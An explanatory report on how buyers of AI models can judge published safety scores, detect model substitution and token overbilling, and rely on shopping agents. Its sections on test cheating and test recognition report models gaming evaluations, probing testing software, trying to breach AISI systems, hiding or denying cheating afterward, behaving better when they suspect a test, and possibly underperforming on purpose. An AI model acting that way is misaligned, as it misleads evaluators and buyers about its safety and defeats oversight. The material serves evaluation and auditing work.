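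The lower weight is hard for the buyer to keep. Once suppliers have responded to 0.59, their scores are less distorted, and the buyer could interpret them most accurately with a weight of 0.74. If suppliers expect the buyer to switch to that weight, they will game more from the start. An outside auditor could hold the buyer to the announced formula, as with Che's low weight on quality.

The right weight also depends on how much suppliers gain from inflating a score and how easily they can do it. If many buyers adopt the same score, so that each point is worth twice as much to suppliers and they inflate it twice as much at any given weight, the best committed weight falls to 0.42. If a test is harder to game and the inflation halves, the best committed weight rises to 0.77. Buyers should therefore give more weight to scores from tests with private items, like those Gray Swan uses, and less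 to scores that many other buyers use.

A buyer that uses several measures can shift weight among them. Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, finds that the most accurate combined score underweights some measures to discourage suppliers from distorting them, and overweights others so that the score is still right on average. He also shows that a buyer can do better by seeing only the combined score. If it saw each measure separately, it would be tempted to read each one as accurately as possible, and suppliers would expect that. An independent rating service could provide such a score, although a buyer that also sets a minimum standard for one kind of harm would still need to know whether each model meets it.

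All of this is a reason to trust a safety score less, but it doesn't change the cost of a serious harm. Che, by contrast, under-rewards quality to reduce the winning seller's profit. Suppose that models of a certain type cause an average of ten serious harms per 10,000 tasks, that one of them has a published rate of two, and that each harm costs $5,000. At face value, that model's expected harm costs $1.00 per task. If the buyer gives the difference between the published rate and the average a weight of 0.59, its estimate becomes 10 − 0.59 × 8 = 5.28 harms per 10,000 tasks, which cost $2.64 per task.

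A buyer might instead apply the 0.59 to the cost of a harm, cutting it from $5,000 to $2,950 and making the model's expected harm appear to cost only 59 cents per task. Both adjustments shrink the gap between this model and an average one from $4.00 to $2.36, so the buyer would choose the same model either way. But the two adjustments lead to opposite decisions about precautions. If a human review costs $1.50 per task and prevents the serious harms, only the buyer who distrusts the score will pay for it.

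## Whether published test scores predict behaviour in use

How much a buyer should distrust a score depends on what made it wrong. A published score can be too high because the provider showed only its best results, because the model cheated on the test, or because the model recognized the test and behaved better than it does in use. Only the first requires a choice by the provider, and even that choice can be innocent, since a developer with ten candidate versions will naturally release the one that scored best. Models can learn to cheat or recognize tests during training without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. A penalty for lying therefore gives buyers limited protection, because an honest provider can publish a misleading score.

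### Choosing which results to publish

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. It converts the votes into chess-style ratings, on which a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few developers had privately tested many versions and published only the score of the one they released. The researchers collected 5,864 matches between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but found none from academic labs.

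Publishing the best of several results overstates quality even if every test is fair. Suppose a model's true rating is 1,200, and a test is equally likely to give 1,190 or 1,210. One test gives 1,200 on average. If the developer runs two tests and publishes the higher result, that result is 1,210 three times out of four, so the published rating averages 1,205. With five tests, the average is above 1,209.

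After 3,000 votes, an Arena rating is typically off by about 6 points. A developer that tested 50 identical copies and published the best result would gain about 14 points on average, though Arena's estimate is 11. The gain is larger if the versions differ in quality, but then most of it comes from picking a better version. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best scorer of 50 will score about 47 points above the average version, and its true rating will be about 43 points higher.

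The gain from testing several versions depends on how much a developer's versions differ, which outsiders don't know. In the summary of Singh and colleagues' findings, ten versions add about 100 points, while in their detailed simulation 20 versions add about 50. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair defense, although "best" here means the version that Arena's voters like most.

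Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. In an experiment on the live leaderboard, the team entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score can gain four places from that noise.

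Private testing also gives developers examples of what voters ask. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. On 500 questions taken from Arena, the copy with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the copy with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. On a separate test of general knowledge, the two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9%. The results show that a model can improve a lot on one test without getting better at another. Arena pointed out that the 500 questions are a fixed set and that an AI judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how live voters would respond.

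The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena, in its first reply, skipped the main issue, which is that developers could quietly drop the versions that scored badly. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let a developer test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version early. After the release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. These votes correct for luck, because the developer didn't use them to choose the version, but buyers still can't see how many other versions the developer tried.

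Arena has also become stricter about what developers enter. In 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized to please voters. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. To get a leaderboard score before a model's public release, a developer must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

Selective publication matters more for safety, where a single clean result can look like proof. Model B causes one serious harm in 5,000 tasks, so a test of 5,000 tasks has a 37% chance of finding none. A developer that runs the test five times has a 90% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. Buyers could require developers to register each test before running it and to publish every result, but unregistered tests would still be hard to detect.

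### Cheating on the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they must find a hidden string of characters without going outside set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and probing the testing software for the answer. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

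| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because it used an AI monitor to find the cheating, and the monitor may have missed some. If the runs are independent, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter.

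One of the tasks was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. When asked about their behavior afterward, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

These rates count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised scores. AISI's staff read the transcripts before publishing capability results and believe that no successful cheating remains in those results. Without such checks, a leaderboard's ranking can be badly wrong. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an entry that fell from first place to fourteenth in a clean rerun.

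Testers who find cheating have to decide how to count it. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats successfully on 14 and fails the other 26. If the tester counts the cheating runs as successes, the model scores 74%. If the tester excludes them, it scores 60 out of 86, or 70%. Buyers should count them as failures, which gives 60%, because a faked result at work is a failure, and often a hidden one. They should also use the cheating rate as evidence about the model's honesty, as they can with Gray Swan's figures.

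Weak tests can inflate scores even when a model doesn't cheat. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews research on the SWE-bench software problems. In one study, an AI system's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4% after researchers corrected for solutions that had leaked into the task descriptions or that weak tests had wrongly accepted. In another, adding stronger tests changed the leaderboard ranking in about 25% to 41% of cases.

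### Models that recognize tests

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that new models are getting harder to monitor and often suspect that they are being tested. Their safety scores then measure how they behave when they think someone is checking, which may be better than how they behave in use.

A model can learn to recognize tests without being trained to do so. Researchers at OpenAI found that models reasoned more about the test situation during training meant to make them more capable. They say that test recognition has already affected the results of some safety evaluations. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching US models within a few months.

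Test scores can rank a less safe model first if models differ in how often they recognize tests and how they respond. The ranking would still be right if every model improved its behaviour by the same amount when tested. But suppose one model causes harm on 2% of ordinary tasks and only 0.5% of tasks that it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes nine tests in ten. Its measured rate is 0.65%. A second model causes harm on 1% of tasks whether or not it suspects a test. A buyer who goes by the scores will choose the first model, which causes harm twice as often in ordinary use.

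A bad safety score is still informative, because a model that causes harm even when it suspects it is being tested is unlikely to be safer at work. A buyer can therefore use a recognizable test to reject models, but should want more evidence before approving one that passes. On tests of dangerous abilities, low scores can be the ones that need more evidence, since models may deliberately underperform, as O'Brien describes in *Evaluation Awareness*.

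Buyers should also ask how often a model recognized the test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked whether a conversation came from a test, said yes for almost 100% of standard tests but only 5.4% of real conversations. Models may not consider this question unless asked, and recognizing a test doesn't always change what they do. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, warns that as models become more capable, those that behave well only in tests will get harder to detect.

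### Test scores and failures after release

Very little published work checks whether test scores predict failures in use. The main exception is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI, so they could compare forecasts with what happened after the company released its models. Their method replays real conversations:

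1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have an AI grader check the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool.
4. Treat the share of bad answers as a forecast. After the release, run the same checks on real conversations and compare.

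Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Such prompts help show how a model can fail, but a better score on them doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures in ordinary use.

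The replays predicted the actual rates fairly well, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor, although they were better for 8 of the 11 types of misbehavior whose rates changed substantially. So for a small update, a buyer might do about as well by using the previous version's record, but a replay is more useful when the new model behaves differently.

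Some errors were very large. The replays predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

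The study also provides little evidence about the work that routers handle. Its main comparison left out business accounts, coding agents and software that calls the models directly. All the models came from one developer, and the graders were AI models. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a position paper, argues that systems with strong benchmark results are often not reliably useful in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that tests before deployment had not captured. Buyers still can't look up whether developers with better safety scores have fewer incidents per task.

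### Keeping test items private

Private test items stay out of training data, and they also prevent agents from tailoring their work to the cases they can see. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), agents work on long engineering tasks with some visible test cases, and the benchmark grades them on hidden ones. The three strongest models would have scored 64 if graded on the visible cases, but they scored 48 on the hidden ones. On 14 tasks where the agents had closely predicted their visible scores, they predicted a drop of 7 points on the hidden cases, but the actual drop was 20 points.

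The visible scores were more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how well each one performed. One model would have risen from eighth place to fifth, but on some design tasks the order stayed mostly the same even though the scores were 13 to 19 points too high. Hidden items therefore matter most to a buyer that sets a minimum score. If the minimum were 60, the three strongest models would pass on the visible scores but fail on the hidden ones.

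The tester has to pay for new items as old ones leak or become familiar. Letting users write the questions is cheaper, but users repeat questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions they received from Arena in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. Arena also shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests. Keeping items hidden doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test or attacking the testing software, so someone still has to read the transcripts.

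### Independent testers

An independent tester can publish every result, which prevents developers from showing only their best scores. It can also look for cheating that the developer missed or had little reason to report. AISI says that manual checks for cheating slow its work. It also says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another testing organization.

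Independent testing can also stop when buyers need it. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it resumed most of its evaluations about the start of October. Developers kept releasing models in the meantime, so a buyer that relied on AISI alone would have had to wait for its results or choose without them.

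The UK government says that AISI is funded by taxpayers and tests leading models before and after deployment. Other testers earn money from the companies they assess. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Arena sells private evaluations to AI developers, including tests of unreleased models. A tester that depends on such fees has a reason to keep developers happy, though this doesn't show that Arena's rankings are biased.

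Buyers could pay instead, but each would benefit from a published test even if it didn't contribute, so most would probably let others pay. A marketplace could solve this by adding a small fee to every task. A tenth of a cent on each of 80 million tasks would raise $80,000, enough for the long test of model C that accepts a few harms.

Outside testers also lack the developers' private conversations, but they can replay public ones. When OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect a large difference between two models but not a small one.

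### Testing on the buyer's own work

Even a score obtained honestly may not predict how well a model will do a buyer's work. *AlphaEval* (2026) contains 94 tasks based on companies' real requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 when it ran in Claude Code, a program that lets the model use tools and files, but only 53 in Codex, a rival program. Performance also ranged from 62 on technology research to 30 on human resources. A company that bought the model for human resources based on its overall score would probably get worse results than it expected.

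A buyer can replay its own past tasks much as OpenAI replays conversations. Running 500 of them on each of the three invented models would cost $260, plus grading. This would usually rank the models correctly on ordinary failures, but 500 tasks are too few to compare the models on serious harms.

When buyers test a model by replaying their own past tasks, the seller can't choose which results they see, and the model is less likely to recognize a test. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. However, past tasks may not resemble future ones, especially if people give a better model harder work.

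Agents are harder to test this way because their actions have effects. A buyer that replays a refund request on its live system might pay the refund twice. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions, a second AI model imitated the tools, using a copy of the files and a record of earlier tool responses. With this information, another model found it almost impossible to tell the replays from real sessions. Few small buyers could build such a system themselves.

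Automation may make simpler tests affordable. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) describes a program that connects to a company's own servers, writes tasks for agents to do with them and scores the results. In a trial on other servers, 24 models each attempted 750 tasks three times. The best model succeeded all three times on 51% of the tasks, and the worst on 7%. Those differences are large enough to help a buyer choose. A buyer would still need to add checks for harm done along the way, because the trial measured whether agents finished their tasks.

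## Whether buyers receive the model and the bill that were advertised

A test score describes the exact model that was tested. If a provider serves something else under that model's name, buyers may learn little from the score about the answers they are paying for, even if it is accurate.

A provider might substitute another model for the advertised one on every request, or on only some requests, which researchers call partial substitution or dilution. It might also serve a compressed copy of the advertised model without saying so. This compression, called quantization, stores each of the model's billions of numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and computing time but slightly changes the answers. Quantization is normal practice when the provider discloses it.

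Suppose a host sells the invented model B at 10 cents a task. Running B costs the host 8 cents and running A costs 2 cents, so the host earns 2 cents when it runs B and 8 cents when it secretly runs A instead. If it diverts one task in ten to A, its average profit rises 30%, from 2 cents to 2.6. The buyer's failure rate rises from 3% to 3.5%, which is easy to miss. Over a million tasks, however, the expected number of serious harms almost doubles, from 200 to 380. At $5,000 per harm, the buyer's expected loss grows by $900,000, while the host gains $6,000.

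### Unofficial resellers

The clearest evidence of model substitution comes from unofficial resellers of closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Many of their customers live in countries where the official services are unavailable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three in depth. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a medical benchmark through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

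They also ran fingerprint tests, which try to identify a model from the way it answers, on 24 endpoints, and 11 endpoints failed. (An endpoint is the address where a provider offers one model.) Safety results were unpredictable too. Some resold models scored as almost twice as harmful as the official version, and others scored as less harmful.

Zhang and colleagues note that the low medical score shows customers weren't getting the equivalent of Google's service, but not why. A fingerprint that matches a different model is stronger evidence of substitution, though not conclusive. Neither result shows that a reseller meant to deceive anyone, since its supplier may have misled it. These failure rates also can't be generalized to established hosts, because anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services and the researchers excluded marketplaces such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send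 requests.

### Different results from the same open model

Established hosts of open-weight models can still differ a lot. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, sent test questions to competing providers through a marketplace, fixing the provider for each request. These are some of their results for Llama 3.3 70B, with prices per million tokens:

| Test | DeepInfra ($0.21) | Cloudflare ($1.27) | Best provider |
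|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 96% | 56% | 96% |
| General knowledge | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Writing code | 84% | 63% | 84% |

Cloudflare charged six times as much as DeepInfra and did far worse on math. He et al. don't claim to know why. Compression, a software fault, different settings or the marketplace itself could all produce such a gap. In one of their early runs, a limit on answer length cut off a strong model's reasoning and made the model look badly degraded.

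Gaps this large were rare. For example, all eight providers of DeepSeek V3.1 scored between 94% and 96% on the same math test. But price did not help identify the exceptions. Across 21 combinations of model and test, more expensive providers were consistently faster, but the median correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05.

The list price is also an imperfect guide to what a buyer will spend, because answer length varies by provider. For the same model and test, the provider with the longest answers typically produced 35% more text than the one with the shortest, and in one case three times as much.

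Measuring providers directly can save a lot of money. Where accuracy differed between providers, He and colleagues chose the cheapest one within five points of the best and available more than 90% of the time. This cut the price by a median of 50% compared with the most expensive provider. But the measurements go out of date. The best choice changed in 4 of 17 cases within 13 days and in 2 of 18 over the next month, although prices hardly moved.

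Their system for keeping up with such changes, FACET, certifies each provider separately for each kind of task:

1. The buyer starts by sending all its work to a trusted provider, which may be expensive.
2. FACET sends test questions to a cheaper candidate and grades the answers.
3. After at least 12 graded answers, it certifies the candidate if its accuracy is within 8 points of the best provider's and no more than 3 points below the buyer's floor.
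4. It moves work to the cheapest certified provider, keeps grading, and withdraws the certificate if accuracy drops.

Separate certificates matter because a provider like Cloudflare in the table could pass in general knowledge but fail in math. In a 36-hour trial with 12 providers of Llama 3.3 70B, FACET moved most of the work from a provider charging $1.04 per million tokens to one charging $0.21. Including the test questions, this cost 57% less than using only the trusted provider. No provider got worse during the trial, so only simulations have tested whether FACET withdraws certificates in time. Small samples led FACET to reject some good providers, so the researchers raised the minimum to 20 answers and allowed for sampling error.

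FACET depends heavily on its grader. In one simulation, the grader accepted 90% of a bad provider's wrong answers, and FACET sent 73% of requests to providers below the floor. Grading the test questions against known answers cut this share to 5%. Adding independent checks of 5% of live answers cut it to 0.4%. Even with perfect grading, 20 answers are far too few to judge rare harms.

### Why substitution is hard to prove

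Low accuracy can justify leaving a provider, but it doesn't prove that the provider substituted a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* why substitution is hard to prove from answers alone. The same model can give different answers on different hardware and software. Even with randomness turned off, answers from commercial services never fully matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

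To check which model a seller is running, an auditor has to compare patterns over many answers, and compression barely changes those patterns. One kind of text classifier can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but classifiers of that kind were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, at telling a model from its compressed copy. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either. The answer may identify the model's family, but it is rarely reliable about size or compression, and a hidden instruction can make the model give a false identity.

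Substitution is even harder to detect when a provider swaps the model for only some requests. One statistical test could distinguish a large Llama model from its compressed copy, but it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the copy. A dishonest provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each token give stronger evidence of which model a provider is running. But many providers don't release these probabilities, and the auditor needs its own copy of the model to compare them with.

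### Audits that use only the answers

Newer audits detect partial substitution better. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present IRIS, which asks a model for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. The auditor first collects answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model and from likely substitutes. It then counts how many of the suspect provider's answers are unusual for the advertised model, and estimates the diverted share as:

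*share = (suspect's rate − honest rate) / (substitute's rate − honest rate)*

Suppose 2% of the real model's answers are unusual in this sense, and 62% of the substitute's are. If 14% of the suspect service's answers are unusual, the estimated share that came from the substitute is (14 − 2) / (62 − 2), or 20%.

IRIS is designed to distinguish model substitution from honest changes of settings. It is meant to ignore an increase in temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, because that doesn't save the provider money under token billing. In one test, IRIS estimated a diverted share of 4% after a temperature change, compared with 53% after a change of model.

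The number of requests needed to detect diversion depends on how much the provider diverts. When the models behaved clearly differently, about 8 requests were enough to detect a 40% share, and 64 were enough for 5%. A stricter version of the test used 80 requests. It detected a 30% share 85% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest provider 1.7% of the time. These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models tested. The other pairs, many of them closely related, were too similar to tell apart reliably.

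IRIS could also tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers hosting the same open model. The paper attributes these differences to compression and low-level software. A buyer that treated every difference as fraud would therefore accuse honest hosts.

*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this problem by defining in advance which differences are acceptable. It works on ordinary requests, but the auditor must be able to run the advertised model, so it suits only open-weight models. It measures how surprising each answer is to that model, where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The audit has four steps:

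1. For each answer, add up the surprise of its tokens and subtract the total that the model would expect on average.
2. Divide the result by its standard deviation to get a score, *z*.
3. Find the temperature at which the *z* scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This absorbs honest changes that shift all the answers together.
4. Count the answers with *z* above 3, and flag the provider if there are too many.

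The auditor sets a limit on unusual answers by running the real model under 16 to 19 acceptable setups, which vary in temperature, repetition penalty and compression level. For each setup, it finds a count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these counts as the limit. With 200 requests, the limit was between 5 and 8. The researchers also required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for each of the 26 ordinary honest endpoints they tested on the live market, and the highest rate was 6.9%.

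These are the chances that API-TAIL would catch a provider that sold Qwen3.8-27B but diverted some requests, based on 200 typical user requests:

| Substitute | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
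| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

API-TAIL usually catches a switch to a different family of models but can completely miss a switch to the previous release. It also isn't meant to catch undisclosed compression, because its acceptable setups include compressed copies. It flagged one endpoint in 79% to 99% of audits because the provider adds its own instructions to each request, a practice the provider openly documents.

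For closed models, an auditor can compare a reseller's responses with those from the developer's official service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this by repeatedly asking for a letter, number or color and comparing how often each choice comes up. The test usually detected full substitution of one model for another among 16 current models. But a small change in settings can also trigger it, so a buyer can't tell from the result whether the model was replaced or only its settings changed.

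These audits are cheap enough for even a small buyer to repeat every month. The one by Miao and colleagues takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, once the auditor has recorded how the official model usually responds. API-TAIL takes 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Repeating an audit makes a false alarm more likely, however. If each audit had a 6.9% chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider, 12 independent audits would have a 58% chance of flagging it at least once. After a flag, a buyer should therefore run a second, larger audit before accusing anyone.

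Diverting even a small share of tasks can make a service less safe. If the host in the earlier example diverted only 5% of tasks from B to A, serious harms would rise by 45%. A host could also learn to recognize requests for random numbers and answer them with the advertised model. Buyers can hinder this evasion by running API-TAIL on answers from their daily work, because ordinary requests are harder to single out. Payment rules can also make substitution less profitable, but only if buyers notice the drop in quality.

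### Bills that count too many tokens

A provider can also overcharge while serving the right model. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". If the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", the buyer pays twice as much for the same word. The provider's costs stay the same, so it keeps the extra charge as profit.

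Competition on list prices can make overreporting of tokens worse. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, and a dishonest rival advertises $8 but reports 25% more tokens. Both charge the same amount for the same text, but a router that compares list prices would choose the rival. Skewed token prices can also mislead such a router without a false report.

If providers had to publish token probabilities, buyers could challenge an implausible way of splitting the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard, but they also show that a provider can overcharge without finding it. Using a simple method and a high temperature, a provider could overcharge for a small Llama model's answers by up to 11% without reporting an implausible split. Under stricter limits on which tokens the model could choose, the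 gain fell to 1.8% or 0.3%.

Charging by the character removes a provider's incentive to misreport how a text was split into tokens. If two splits have different prices, the provider gains by reporting the more expensive one. To remove the incentive, every split must have the same price, including the one in which each character is its own token. If the bill is a sum of token prices, each token must therefore cost the sum of its characters' prices. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens and averages four characters per token could charge $2.50 per million characters and earn about the same overall.

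Charging by the character makes honest providers' profits less predictable, because their computing costs still depend on tokens. If the provider in this example spends $8 per million tokens, it loses money on any answer that averages fewer than 3.2 characters per token. In the researchers' experiment with the small Llama model, 6% to 8% of answers lost money, depending on the provider's usual margin. Many of these answers were in languages other than English, so providers might charge more for those languages or serve them less well.

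Charging by the character also doesn't stop a provider from making answers longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) found behavior consistent with deliberately inflated output in 7 of the 15 live services it tested. This isn't proof, because answer lengths also vary among honest providers of the same model. Buyers can limit their losses by comparing the total bill per completed task.

An outside auditor with access to the model can check token counts. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), such an auditor needed only about 70 requests to catch a provider that misreported token counts. Hidden reasoning, which buyers of many models pay for but can't see, is much harder to check. In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues conclude that billing audits need evidence the provider doesn't control.

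### What buyers can require from providers

The simplest requirement is an exact version identifier that covers the release, the level of compression and any instructions the provider adds. Of the 37 endpoints examined in *API-TAIL*, 10 didn't state their level of compression. Compression labels are useful but not sufficient. He and colleagues found that two endpoints with the same label can differ sharply in accuracy.

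Buyers should also ask for notice before a provider changes anything the identifier covers, so they know when to test again. Providers can't warn buyers about faults they haven't detected themselves. In the measurements by He and colleagues, one provider's accuracy fell below the floor within 13 days without any announcement. So buyers still need to run occasional checks of their own.

Hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the host can't secretly alter. The chip can attest to which software and model it is running, though buyers have to trust the chip maker. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model, it reduced total output by about 15% with one request at a time but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how commercial hosts work. The main obstacle is adoption,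 since hosts have to offer the service and someone has to publish a trustworthy fingerprint of the genuine model for comparison.

Cryptographic proofs avoid that last requirement. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can show that it ran a specific model on a specific request without revealing the model's contents. Checking a proof takes little computation, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the overhead of producing one as the main obstacle. In *Sable* (2026), one of the newest systems, producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the work it verifies. If costs rise in proportion to time, proving a task that costs 8 cents to run would cost between $3.28 and $4.

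At that price, a buyer could afford proofs only for a sample. It could pick 50 answers at random after receiving them and ask the host to prove each one. A host that had diverted 10% of its requests would have a 99.5% chance of failing at least one of these proofs. The proofs would cost up to $200, far more than a statistical audit, but they could also reveal a switch to the previous release or an undisclosed compressed copy.

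A faster method checks only part of each calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host first commits to a record of the whole calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, then reveals a small part of it for the buyer to check. An older full-proof system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a small Llama model. However, the partial check requires more data, about 3.4 MB compared with 0.18 MB for zkLLM, and gives less certainty than a full proof.

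Buyers also need to check what a proof covers. If it covers the model but not the full input, a host could add hidden instructions to a request and still produce a valid proof.

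## Whether buying agents follow the rule they are given

Accurate scores and bills help a buyer only if its software applies the buyer's rule. A router that computes a formula applies the rule exactly. A buying agent is usually a language model that reads the rule and the listings as text, and its choice can also depend on things like the order of the listings or a seller's praise for its own product.

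### What moved agents in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an online shop to measure these effects. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and an agent had to buy one for a shopper with no particular requirements. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, such as staplers and washing machines. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and which products had a "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or low-stock tag, so that they could separate the effect of each change from the appeal of the product.

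The first two rows of this table follow from the estimated effects and describe eight identical products. The other rows start with a product that the agent would normally buy 10% of the time.

| How often the agent buys the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the best position | 27% | 37% | 20% |
| In the worst position | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| With a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
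| With an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

An agent that ignored position would buy from each of the eight positions 12.5% of the time. All three models chose the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 tended to choose the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. These biases can also change without warning, as when an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched the row it chose most often from the bottom to the top.

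Some of these habits may be reasonable, since a shop's endorsement is often evidence of quality and real shops tend to put better products first. But position carried no information in this shop, and telling the agents to ignore it barely reduced their position bias. The bias also remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

The agents were much better at following firm limits than at making choices left to their judgment. The newest models almost never broke an instruction that named a budget, a color or a brand. But when one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. A buyer can therefore expect an agent to follow a minimum requirement more reliably than a set of weights for different criteria.

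Sellers can exploit these tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description, using its competitors' sales figures but without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the most successful one added 23.6 points. A seller that can test many descriptions would keep the ones that work.

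### What tests on newer models found

Newer models still have these biases, though some settings reduce them. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models over 7,000 shopping sessions and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. But more reasoning costs more, and a buyer that uses an agent to save money may prefer a small, fast model.

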